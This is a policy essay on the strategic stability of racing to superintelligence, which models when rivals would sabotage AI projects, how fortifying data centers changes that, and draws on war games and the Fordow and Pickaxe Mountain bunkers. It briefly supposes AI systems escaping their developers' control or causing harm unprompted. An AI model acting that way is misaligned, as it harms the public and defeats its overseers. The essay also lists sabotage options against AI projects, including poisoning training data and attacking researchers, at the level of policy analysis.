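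Partial defense is worthwhile for the builder. Its average result rises from 0 to 10 when q falls from 0.7 to 0.5, so that much protection is worth up to 10 to it. It has even more reason to keep improving its defenses, because getting q down to 0.1 would bring it 75. The harm falls mostly on the rival, and a government that cares mainly about its own position may well accept that.

Whether strong defense is better than partial defense depends on the risk that the builder loses control of its AI, which the table leaves out. Suppose the builder ignores this risk, and that a completed project would on average lower the two countries' combined result by another 80. That result would then be −105 if nobody attacked and −100 if the rival attacked with q at 0.5, since half the attacks would prevent the harm. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely might therefore prefer frequent sabotage to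 projects that are safe from it. That may be why Hendrycks and colleagues worry about fortified data centers even though attacking one could start a war.

### What widens or closes the middle range

The rival attacks if q is above C/L, and the builder is willing to risk an attack by building if q is below 1 − (K + D)/G. An attack requires both conditions, so no value of q leads to one if C/L and (K + D)/G add up to 1 or more.

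| Change to the example | Builder holds back if q is above | Rival attacks if q is between | Builder goes ahead undisturbed if q is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Higher costs for both (K + D = 70, C = 35) | 0.35 | No attacks | 0.35 |
| Higher stakes (G = L = 200) | 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rival less afraid (L = 40) | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Equal sharing of the benefits (G = L = 50) | 0.4 | No attacks | 0.4 |
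| Heavier retaliation (C = 50) | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 |

With K + D at 70 and C at 35, the builder would risk an attack only if q were below 0.3, but the rival would attack only if q were above 0.35, so no value of q leads to an attack. When defense lowers q below 0.35, the countries move directly from deterrence to an undisturbed project.

Higher stakes have the opposite effect. If success is worth 200 instead of 100, the builder and the rival will both accept worse odds, and attacks occur across most of the range. This is a problem for MAIM because its argument starts from the premise that the stakes are enormous.

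A builder could try to make its rival less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it, but that reassurance might keep a less certain adversary from starting a preventive war. Delaney suggests that the United States could, for example, instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement AI without that safeguard, though he suspects the United States would be reluctant to limit itself so strictly.

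In the model, reassurance makes the rival tolerate the project, so the builder can go ahead undisturbed with q as high as 0.5. Reassurance also addresses only the fear of conquest. A rival that expects the builder to lose control of its AI would still have a large L, whatever the builder promised to do with the AI.

In the example, lowering the cost of an attack, C, would lead to more attacks without deterring the builder. The builder holds back only above 0.6, however low C is, because below that it already expects an attack and goes ahead anyway. C would fall if other governments came to agree with Hendrycks and Khoja, who regard sabotage as self-defense and think that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. Saboteurs would then have less to fear from sanctions and condemnation. Outside the model, a lower C could also help deterrence, since real builders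 may doubt that a rival would dare to attack.

### Defense on one side and on both

In the example so far, only one country has had a project. Now suppose that two countries, A and B, can each build one and attack the other's. If both finish, each is equally likely to be first, and the winner gains 100 while the loser loses 100. The costs stay the same, and defenses are free.

| Defenses | q against A | q against B | What happens | Result for A | Result for B |
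| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| A partly defended | 0.4 | 0.7 | A builds, B attacks | 20 | −80 |
| A strongly defended | 0.1 | 0.7 | A builds undisturbed | 75 | −100 |
| Both partly defended | 0.4 | 0.4 | Both build and both attack | −60 | −60 |
| Both strongly defended | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both race undisturbed | −25 | −25 |

When A has strong defenses and its rival B does not, A gains a monopoly. B can't stop A's project, and B would gain nothing by starting its own because A could still wreck it. This case most resembles a one-sided missile shield. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has enough ability to sabotage it.

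If both countries have strong defenses, neither can expect a monopoly, but neither can restrain the other. Both are worse off than if they had stayed vulnerable, because they pay for a race that neither is more likely to win. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that both sides move more slowly under mutual deterrence than in a race.

Each country still has a reason to defend itself. Strong defenses raise A's result from 0 to 75 if B is exposed, and from −100 to −25 if B is strongly defended. B is in the same position, so both defend and get −25, when they would have gotten 0 if both stayed exposed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

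*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper about the United States and China, describes the same kind of trap. In its simplest game, the two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Root finds that repeating the game makes the rivalry less stable, even though repetition often helps players escape a prisoner's dilemma by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. Powerful new weapons and the option of a preemptive strike also make it less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when the game includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

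Real countries are not as evenly matched as A and B. If A were far ahead, B would gain little from defending its own losing project and would care much more about being able to stop A's. A would gain more from defenses than B, so it would probably be less willing to give them up.

### A race in which nobody can sabotage anyone

Strong defenses on both sides would leave the two countries in something like the race that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyzes, in which neither country can attack the other. Two identical countries choose when to deploy an artificial general intelligence. Waiting gives them more time for safety research, which makes disaster less likely, but the first to deploy takes all or nearly all of the prize. A disaster ruins both countries no matter who causes it.

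Let V be the value of the prize, p the chance that the AI is safe, I the investment needed and R the harm a disaster would do to each country. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth pV − (1 − p)R − I on average, and coming second is worth −(1 − p)R. The expected harm from a disaster is the same in both cases, so a country prefers to deploy first whenever pV is greater than I, however large R is.

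For example, let V be 100, p 0.8 and I 20.

| Cost of disaster to each country | Result of deploying first | Result of coming second | Prize needed to prefer going first | Prize needed for deployment to be worthwhile in itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | −40 | −100 | 25 | 150 |
| 1,000 | −140 | −200 | 25 | 275 |

A prize of 100 doesn't justify the risk in either row, but both countries rush for it because coming second is worse by 60. The gap between the two required prizes, which Tan calls the "suicide region," grows as the possible disaster gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that waits can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

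The cancellation depends heavily on the assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys at once. Tan accepts this and says the model applies to a race already under way. An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) covers the period before the race, when both countries can still choose restraint. In Tan's description of that model, safe development can become stable once the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

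The shared danger has no effect in Tan's race, but it would no longer cancel out if sabotage were possible, because a country that held back could still stop its rival. If a completed project in the original one-builder example carries an expected harm from disaster of 20 for each country, the builder's G falls from 100 to 80 and the rival's L rises from 100 to 120. The builder then holds back if q is above 0.5 instead of 0.6, so deterrence becomes somewhat easier.

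A Lowy Institute article presents the "suicide region" argument to general readers and urges them to drop the "comforting delusion that deterrence will save us." That goes further than the model can support, because the model leaves out sabotage. It can show what a race might look like after deterrence has failed, or after both sides have made their data centers very hard to attack, but it can't show that the threat of sabotage would fail.

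Tan's main remedy, sharing the prize equally, does carry over. If the country that comes second receives half the prize, neither country will rush, however large the prize is. Equal sharing also removed the attacks in the simpler model. Tan is less hopeful about monitoring. It would calm a race while both countries were far from finishing, but a country that learned its rival was about to win might deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

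### Delay, error, companies and repeated attacks

The simple model assumes that an attack either stops a project for good or fails. If successful sabotage only delays the builder, it removes only a fraction f of the gain. The rival then attacks if qf is above 0.2, and the builder holds back if qf is above 0.6. When f is below 0.6, even sabotage that is certain to work won't deter the builder. Because the builder's lead matters more than the date it finishes, a one-year delay might make f close to 1 for a builder only months ahead and close to 0 for one five years ahead.

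Both governments also have to estimate q, and they may disagree. Suppose q is 0.7 but the builder overrates its defenses and thinks it is 0.1. The builder goes ahead, expecting no attack, and the rival attacks. Secret defenses can cause the reverse mistake. The rival still believes q is 0.7 and launches an attack that will probably fail. Such disagreements can cause attacks even when costs are so high that the middle range has disappeared.

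Such mistakes seem likely because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI power the way they count planes or missiles, so governments will probably disagree about who is ahead. Hidden cyberattacks make this worse, because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker, but admits that this fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions. Suppose a company expects to gain 50 from success and would bear only 15 of the costs, while taxpayers and people near the site would bear the rest. The company would go ahead with q as high as 0.7, while the country as a whole would hold back above 0.6. Between those values, deterrence works only if the government is willing to restrain the company. Delaney expects Washington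 to take more control if China begins attacking AI projects, but by then the threat of attack will already have failed to deter a project.

A rival can also attack more than once. If it makes three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). Defenses that seem adequate against a single attack may therefore be inadequate against several. But the builder can repair damage and improve its defenses between attempts, and each open attack adds to the risk of a wider war.

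### Evidence from tabletop games

No government has yet made these decisions about a superintelligence project in public, so the nearest thing to direct evidence comes from role-playing games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the United States, China and leading technology companies as they compete to develop AI that would transform society.

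In "quite a few" of the games, the side in second place attacked to keep the leader from finishing. In one typical example, China and the technology company Tencent discovered that Google's parent company was close to success, and launched a joint cyber operation to stop the project or steal its results. Last-minute negotiations usually failed to satisfy both countries. Even when the teams reached a hasty agreement, someone often broke it, and a cyber or military conflict followed. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game with the same pattern as evidence that states might strike preemptively in a race to superintelligence.

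These results resemble the model's middle range, in that the leader kept going although an attack was likely, and the runner-up attacked. The exercises MIRI describes, in which sabotage slowed both sides but stopped neither, look like the case where both countries have partial defenses. Abecassis had not seen even missile strikes halt AI development in a game. In the model's terms, f was too small for deterrence to work.

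The games support the claim that defenses matter, at least in cyberspace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that when a team did secret research, its chance of winning often depended on how well it could hack others or keep hackers out. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams also often finished on the same final turn, which left no single winner. If real races tend to end that way, G and L are both smaller than in a winner-takes-all model, so there is less reason to attack.

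But games probably exaggerate how willing governments are to fight. Nobody dies when a player orders a missile strike, so C and D are much lower in a game than in reality, and lower values of C and D widen the middle range. Players also know when the session is about to end, and may see little reason to hold back on the last turn. The lead facilitators, whose recollections are the basis for the paper, say that running the games made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Their experience is a good reason to take that possibility seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about where the thresholds lie, because the games were open-ended exercises, not experiments that varied only the defenses.

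## Whether protection provokes earlier or more violent attacks

In the simple model, the rival has only one kind of attack, with one cost. A real government can choose among several methods and decide when to use them, and defenses may affect both choices. A builder that shuts out hackers may face missiles instead, and one that starts digging a bunker may provoke an attack before the bunker is finished.

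### Losing the quieter options

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at hacking AI projects so that they won't have to bomb them. Hackers could poison training data, corrupt a model's weights or interfere with the software that deals with faulty chips. They think some of these attacks would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout."

*Against racing to AGI* considers what might happen if such attacks stopped working. A large project with state backing would probably have much better security than AI companies have had. It could use large numbers of AIs to fix bugs, and better surveillance might catch saboteurs on the staff. Deterrence would then rest on missiles alone. Suppose one government wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system at a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government considers firing missiles at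 the site to uphold its threat, and so risks nuclear war. If it could still hack the project, the same mistake would probably do far less harm.

This might happen even with imperfect security, if one frightened state lacked the skill to get in or its hackers could not do enough damage to the project that worried it most. But the paper also notes that severe, targeted cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving the states that are best at them. If hackers could never have stopped the project, deterrence already depended on missiles, and better security takes little away from the rival.

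A rival that loses its quiet option won't necessarily choose a violent one. Suppose it would lose 100 if the project succeeded.

| Rival's option | Chance of stopping the project | Cost of attacking | Average gain from attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack, weak security | 60% | 5 | 55 |
| Cyberattack, strong security | 4% | 5 | −1 |
| Missile strike, moderate retaliation | 90% | 60 | 30 |
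| Missile strike, severe retaliation | 90% | 95 | −5 |

With weak security, the rival hacks the project. Once security improves, it launches a missile strike if it expects moderate retaliation and does nothing if it expects severe retaliation. Better security therefore leads to a missile strike only if the rival already thought one worthwhile and preferred hacking because it had fewer downsides. Between nuclear powers, severe retaliation seems the more realistic assumption. But if the rival feared a loss of 200 instead of 100, it would launch the strike even if it expected severe retaliation.

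Saboteurs also have options between hacking and missile strikes. Delaney mentions hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a data center's grid connection, and assassinating leading AI researchers. Better network security would stop none of these. Some are violent, but cutting a cable is much less violent than a missile strike.

Iran's nuclear program provides some evidence that governments use quiet sabotage as a substitute for bombing. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a history of the dispute between Israel and the United States over that program, reports that fear of an Israeli air strike helped persuade the United States to take part in the Stuxnet cyberattack. But quiet sabotage did not end the pressure to bomb. An analysis from Brandeis University describes a cyberattack that had reportedly delayed Iran by at least a year, unexplained explosions in late 2011 and the violent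 death of a nuclear scientist in January 2012, yet doubts that these would be enough still fed speculation about an Israeli strike. A rival that cannot hack a project loses this way of delaying it.

### How much security is too much

Delaney would have supporters of MAIM forgo the strictest security standard so that rivals can still get in. That standard is level 5 on a scale that RAND researchers published in 2024. Roughly, a developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, one at level 4 can withstand routine operations by the leading cyber powers, and one at level 5 can withstand those powers' highest-priority operations.

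Weak security also gives access to people no great power would want to have it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. They fear that a similar group could do much worse with an AI that helped it design a pathogen. Such a group could get that help by stealing a model from a leading developer.

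They would treat the two kinds of intruder differently, restraining great powers by influencing their intentions, and terrorists and rogue states by limiting their capabilities. Hendrycks therefore aims for security that can keep out terrorists but not a superpower, which would be around level 3 or 4.

Security can stop criminals while leaving a superpower able to get in only if the two have very different abilities. North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars by hacking, is already hard to classify as one or the other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to give small groups skills that once belonged only to the best state hackers, such as those behind Stuxnet. As that happens, a developer that wants to keep out criminals will need security nearly good enough to keep out a superpower. A superpower that has stolen a model also may not guard its own copy well.

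Distinguishing between theft and disruption might be more practical. A hacker usually has to get into the research network to copy or alter a model, but can cut off a data center's electricity by attacking the utility. A developer could therefore guard its weights as strictly as possible and still leave its rivals a way to stop the work without missiles. However, the rivals would lose most of their ability to spy on the project, and a government is more likely to attack by mistake when it can't see what a rival is doing.

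Delaney points out that China would have less reason to attack if it could keep stealing American model weights, because the United States might then never gain a large lead. But China might not have enough chips to make full use of the stolen models, and anyone else who found the same way in could steal them too.

For a developer deciding now, strong security looks like a better choice than restraint. Theft is dangerous whether or not anyone is racing to superintelligence, whereas a missile strike of the kind *Against racing to AGI* describes requires a rival that is badly frightened, has run out of milder options and is willing to risk a war.

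### Attacking before a defense is finished

A defense that takes years to build gives a rival a deadline to attack. Suppose an attack today has an 80% chance of stopping a project, but would have only a 20% chance once the owner has finished a bunker. The rival does not know whether the project will ever become dangerous. It will lose 100 if the project becomes dangerous and nobody stops it, and it loses 20 by attacking. If it waits, it can avoid the loss of 20 if the project turns out to be harmless.

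| Chance that the project becomes dangerous | Average gain from attacking now | Average gain from waiting, no bunker | Average gain from waiting, bunker finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | −4 | 12 | 0 |

When the chance of danger is 50%, the rival waits if there is no bunker and attacks at once if it sees one under construction. At 20%, an immediate attack isn't worthwhile either way, so the bunker removes the rival's option to attack later without provoking an attack now.

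The pressure to attack early should be greatest when a defense is slow to build, easy to see and very effective once complete. Burying a data center fits that description best. Interceptors take much less time to install, and a rival may not notice better network security until its hackers fail.

### Fordow and the "zone of immunity"

The closest historical test is Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'15 Years of Incredible Work'* reports that work began in 2006. President Barack Obama revealed the secret site in September 2009. The plant lay under nearly 90 meters of rock, far more than Israeli bombs could penetrate, according to WBHM's *Why America's giant bunker-busting bombs may have failed to reach their target*.

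In November 2011 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, began warning that in about nine months Iran's nuclear program would enter a "zone of immunity," where Israel could no longer do it enough damage. He hinted on CNN that month that this might happen in as little as six months. Makovsky (2011), in *Israel's Closing Window to Strike Iran*, took his comments to mean that without new sanctions Israel was increasingly likely to attack while it still could. *What is the zone of immunity?*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes how people came to treat entry into the zone as a red line that would or should trigger an Israeli strike.

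Israel did not carry out the strike. Barak later said that plans for one had fallen through three times between 2010 and 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). In 2010 the head of the armed forces said they were not ready, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Wanted To Bomb Iran in 2011*. Senior ministers objected to a later plan, and in 2011 the heads of Israel's main intelligence agencies also opposed an attack.

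It is uncertain how close Israel came to attacking Iran. *Restraining an Ally* argues that Israel deliberately created a war scare to push the United States toward harsher sanctions and a firmer military threat. In 2011 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the armed forces and Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to prepare for a possible strike within 15 days. Even Tamir Pardo, who then led Mossad, suspected that the order might be a signal to the Americans. The paper partly attributes the severe sanctions that followed to Israeli pressure. The United States and Iran later opened direct talks, which led to the 2015 nuclear deal. The closing window led to threats and bargaining but no attack.

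The United States did not face the same deadline, because it had bombs that might reach the plant. Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could only give Iran "a black eye" while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch." But Barak told Obama that Israel could not be sure the United States would act. An attack was still possible, but because the plant was so deep, Israel would have to depend on the United States to carry it out.

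The Americans attacked on June 22, 2025, nearly thirteen years after Barak's deadline, during a war between Israel and Iran. Seven B-2 bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound GBU-57s, the heaviest conventional bombs the United States has, on Fordow. American planners had started working on how to destroy the site soon after Iran began to dig.

How much damage they did is still in dispute. Croucher (2026) writes in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* that a leaked American intelligence assessment put the setback to Iran's program at a few months, the defense secretary said years, and the Pentagon settled on one to two years. In October 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said he had seen no sign of repairs at the sites damaged in 2025 and 2026. But Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel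 Strikes* (2026) reports that inspectors still could not verify the status of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade.

Israel's record suggests that protection can delay an attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a secret Syrian facility in 2007, both above ground, but for years did not attack Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant. Fordow's depth probably wasn't the only reason, since Iran also had more sites and they were farther from Israel. Burying the plant did make the eventual attack heavier, and it gave Israel a strong reason to want the United States in the war.

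Fordow is a weaker guide to a contest between the United States and China. Israel could wait partly because it had a stronger ally that could still reach the plant. China would have no such ally if it lost the ability to stop an American project, so it could be more tempted than Israel was to attack while it still can. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, while the United States has enough to destroy China, which gives China a powerful reason not to attack. We can't tell from one case which of these differences matters more.

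Iran could keep its program just short of a bomb for years, but a developer might go from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence in months. A rival that expected this would already face an urgent deadline, and a bunker that took several years to build might make little difference to its decision.

### A deeper bunker

Iran has since been digging at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near its Natanz enrichment plant. The halls may be at least 100 meters down, while the GBU-57 bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 meters. The United States did not strike the site in either its 2025 or its 2026 campaign (TWZ, 2026). Iran was still digging in July while President Trump repeatedly threatened to bomb the site, according to *What to know about Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Gambrell, 2026). In early November, Trump was still only considering an attack.

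This counts against the idea that fortifying a site provokes a strike before the work is finished. The United States was already fighting Iran, so bombing one more site would have been a relatively small further step. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*, says an attack would require proof of nuclear activity inside, new stocks of the heaviest bombs and planning accurate to within meters. The last two requirements suggest another explanation, that the site may already be too well protected to attack with confidence. In that case, burial would have prevented an attack, at least for a while, even before the site was complete.

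Burying facilities deep underground has also led people to discuss more violent weapons. Croucher cites British analysts who think even the GBU-57 would probably have to hit the same point several times. A 2005 study by the National Research Council, an American scientific body, found that a 300-kiloton nuclear weapon that burrowed into the ground before exploding could badly damage granite tunnels about 150 meters down. But no such weapon could go deep enough for the ground to contain the blast. Trump has ruled out using nuclear weapons, and a commentator's claim that the option is under consideration is unproven.

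An underground data center still depends on equipment at the surface, so an attacker would have less need for weapons like these, but it might have to strike again after each repair. CSIS calls bombing Iran every few months unsustainable, and repeated strikes on a nuclear-armed state would be far more dangerous.

### Fortification as a sign of intent

Some people would see a bunker as evidence of its owner's plans. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening combined with secrecy would be "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions, and that rivals could then "justifiably consider sober next steps."

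Officials have reasoned similarly about Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Smackdown in Iran* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said nobody builds a bunker complex for centrifuges inside a mountain "for any peaceful purpose." A Council on Foreign Relations article quotes Barak as conceding that Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a nuclear weapon. Barak thought the leader was first accumulating enriched uranium, centrifuges, extra sites and better protection, so that Israel could no longer stop him when he gave the order.

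They may have been right about Iran, but the bunker alone was weak evidence. Israel had bombed Osirak long before Iran began digging at Fordow, so a government that wanted only civilian nuclear power might also have put its plant under a mountain. Iran's secrecy about Fordow was probably more revealing than the plant's depth.

How much a rival can learn from a fortification depends on how often owners who aren't seeking dominance build one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is seeking dominance, and then sees it fortify a data center.

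| Situation | Share of dominance-seekers that fortify | Share of other developers that fortify | Chance that a developer that fortifies is seeking dominance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has attacked a data center | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Data centers have been attacked for other reasons | 90% | 60% | 27% |

The second row is probably more realistic since the Gulf strikes of 2026, at least in the Gulf. Iran bombed data centers unrelated to superintelligence, so any owner within range of Iranian drones now has an ordinary reason to protect its buildings. Fortification still raises the rival's estimate from 20% to 27% in this example, but that is far from ample confirmation.

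What a fortification reveals about its owner's intentions also depends on its type. Blast walls and interceptors in Abu Dhabi are a sensible response to Iranian drones. A deep cavern in Nevada filled with the newest chips would be harder to explain as a defense against such attacks, though its owner might still fear terrorists or a war over something other than superintelligence. Better cyber security reveals almost nothing, since every company has to guard against criminals.

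Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a state that fortifies its project after refusing to negotiate and ignoring earlier, milder attacks, so they are not inferring hostility from fortification alone. Refusing inspections is suspicious, but a developer whose rivals had just sabotaged its computers would want better protection whatever its aims. Rivals that escalated step by step could therefore treat the response to their own attacks as proof of hostility.

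Because states can have innocent reasons to fortify data centers, a state seeking dominance could describe a hardened site as protection against drones, and its rivals would find it harder to prove otherwise. They might learn more by tracking what goes into the site. *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?* (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that centrifuges there would mean nothing without uranium: "We follow the material." Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. But chips have many more innocent uses than near-weapons-grade uranium, so a rival that had counted every chip in a bunker would still need to know what they were being used for.

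## The case that protected compute makes rivalry safer

Several strategists want governments to protect AI projects instead of leaving them exposed. They argue that a rival has less reason to attack if the attack would probably fail. Even if a bunker tempts a rival to strike during construction, the rival may see no point in striking once it is finished. A government whose own projects could survive an attack also has less to lose by waiting, so it can take time to check an alarming report before acting on it.

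### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller made a version of this argument for RAND in April 2026, under the name AGI Rideout. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at a broad range of complex tasks and can improve itself.

In nuclear strategy, a force can ride out an attack if enough of it survives to hit back. This discourages a first strike and also gives commanders time to check whether a warning is real. If radar shows incoming missiles, a country that relies on exposed silos has minutes to decide whether to launch its missiles or risk losing them, while a country with submarines at sea can wait to see whether anything lands. Supporters of defending silos hoped it would give commanders some of that extra time.

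Frelinger and Mueller want similar patience in the race to AGI. They would have the United States make its "AI ecosystem" harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The ecosystem includes much more than data centers. Mueller lists chip factories, laboratories, power lines, the models themselves, and the people who build and finance them as possible targets. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of the strategy, describes the proposed measures as hardening, redundancy, dispersal, and protection for personnel. It also mentions two new government bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and an intelligence center to watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad.

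Frelinger and Mueller offer Rideout as a way for the United States to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its options open afterward. They do not intend it to win the race or slow it down. According to the critique, they object that a strategy of sprinting to AGI depends on too many things going right. The United States would have to finish first, benefit quickly, keep its advantage, avoid provoking a preventive attack and avoid badly disrupting its own society. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The conditions are probably not independent, since an AI that brings a quick advantage is more likely to bring a lasting one, but the chance that all five hold still can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one.

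According to the critique, Rideout probably would not be as cheap as Frelinger and Mueller suggest, because duplicate sites and tighter security take money and engineers away from research. Mueller concedes much of this in his chapter. A government pays for most defenses in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and an adversary can attack whichever weak point remains. The companies that own most of the American AI industry may also refuse to give up efficiency for protection they don't think they need.

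### Restraint combined with resilience

Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium," begins with the reverse of MAIM's threat. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States could make this its official doctrine. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He would add cooperation against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and visible restraint in using new AI-enabled capabilities against other countries.

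He also wants much better intelligence on foreign AI programs and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. His central proposal is to make society as a whole more resilient. Besides protecting data centers, the United States would secure its infrastructure and networks, train the public, and practice keeping essential services going when systems fail.

The proposal is this broad because Mazarr expects a long series of separate dangers, such as a new pathogen, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or an AI system that causes harm unprompted. He doesn't think two great powers could remedy these by attacking each other's AI. That is convincing for terrorism, since terrorists could be using a model already in circulation. It is less convincing if a rival is about to lose control of a system in a known data center, because sabotage might then be the only remedy left.

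Parts of the proposal also conflict. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as it can about Chinese AI while concealing elements of its own. If both countries did this and were better at hiding than at spying, each would know less about the other than before.

### Hardening backed by retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney suggest a harsher alternative in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its AI projects, and deliberately make it difficult for an enemy to judge their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreement on red lines and escalation. It would also keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

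Mazarr and the supporters of this alternative might build similar defenses for different reasons. He wants China to believe that nobody is about to dominate it. If China saw the United States preserving the option of decisive victory, it would have good reason to believe the opposite.

Mueller thinks that nuclear arsenals already do much to discourage large-scale strikes on American or Chinese AI, because crippling either country's AI industry would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks." Smaller attacks are harder to deter, especially if the attacker expects to remain anonymous. Threatening to destroy a data center in retaliation for the loss of one may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might welcome the exchange. If its own project is worth 10 units to it and the leader's success would do it 100 units of harm, it would be better off giving up its project to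 stop the leader's.

Mueller mentions that putting likely targets near civilians can make retaliation more believable, because an attack on them then seems more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead want data centers far from cities, because they expect that someone may have to attack one and want to minimize deaths and escalation.

### RAND's case against threatening sabotage

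Mueller and Mazarr had already criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a March 2025 commentary written with Iskander Rehman. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive," a phrase Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. They also feared that each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr repeats several of the commentary's other objections. Without nuclear weapons, he says, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, and thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

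Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose a government watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is attempting an intelligence recursion. Its analysts have a 90% chance of spotting that one and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about each of the others. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms will be false.

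Real analysts might find it harder to tell that someone has deployed a superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, yet some senior American officials still did not believe the test had happened. The article predicts that the first deployment of a superintelligence will produce no comparable evidence, and that people may accept only gradually that it has happened.

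*Analytical Evaluation Report* points out that Rideout also depends on intelligence, since its new center would have to notice dangerous military uses of AI early enough for others to prepare. But MAIM needs better intelligence, because acting on a false alarm can do more harm. A government that does so under MAIM may bomb a company that was training a better chatbot, while under Rideout it would spend money on a countermeasure it didn't need.

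The claim about hundreds of targets is less persuasive. A saboteur might only need to hit the few sites large enough for frontier research, at least until the developer moved the work to chips that had been serving customers. And hardening more buildings against missiles adds little if a missile campaign is already hopeless. Mueller seems to recognize this, since he considers the American AI industry hard to attack effectively because of its size and variety, and recommends looking for weaknesses less obvious than the data centers. He also wants to get better at identifying attackers, which would make secret sabotage riskier without giving a rival anything new to fear.

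### Whose fears protection relieves

The claim that a rival won't launch an attack that would fail needs qualification. In the simple model, partial protection can encourage a builder to go ahead while still leaving an attack worthwhile. Mueller adds that a low chance of success discourages an attack only if attacking is costly. In the earlier cyber example, strong security cut an attack's chance of success to 4%, and the rival gave up because each attempt cost it 5 and saved it only 4 on average. If an attempt cost 1, the rival would keep trying. Failed hacking does much less harm than a missile strike, but repeated attempts would do little to calm the two governments.

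The comparison with submarines and silos has a larger problem, because protecting an AI project can let a new threat emerge. In a race to superintelligence, a government that fears sabotage can reduce the risk by protecting its own data centers. But it may be more afraid that its rival's project will succeed, which becomes more likely if the rival protects its data centers. For example, interceptors defending data centers in Texas wouldn't reassure China if it feared an American superintelligence.

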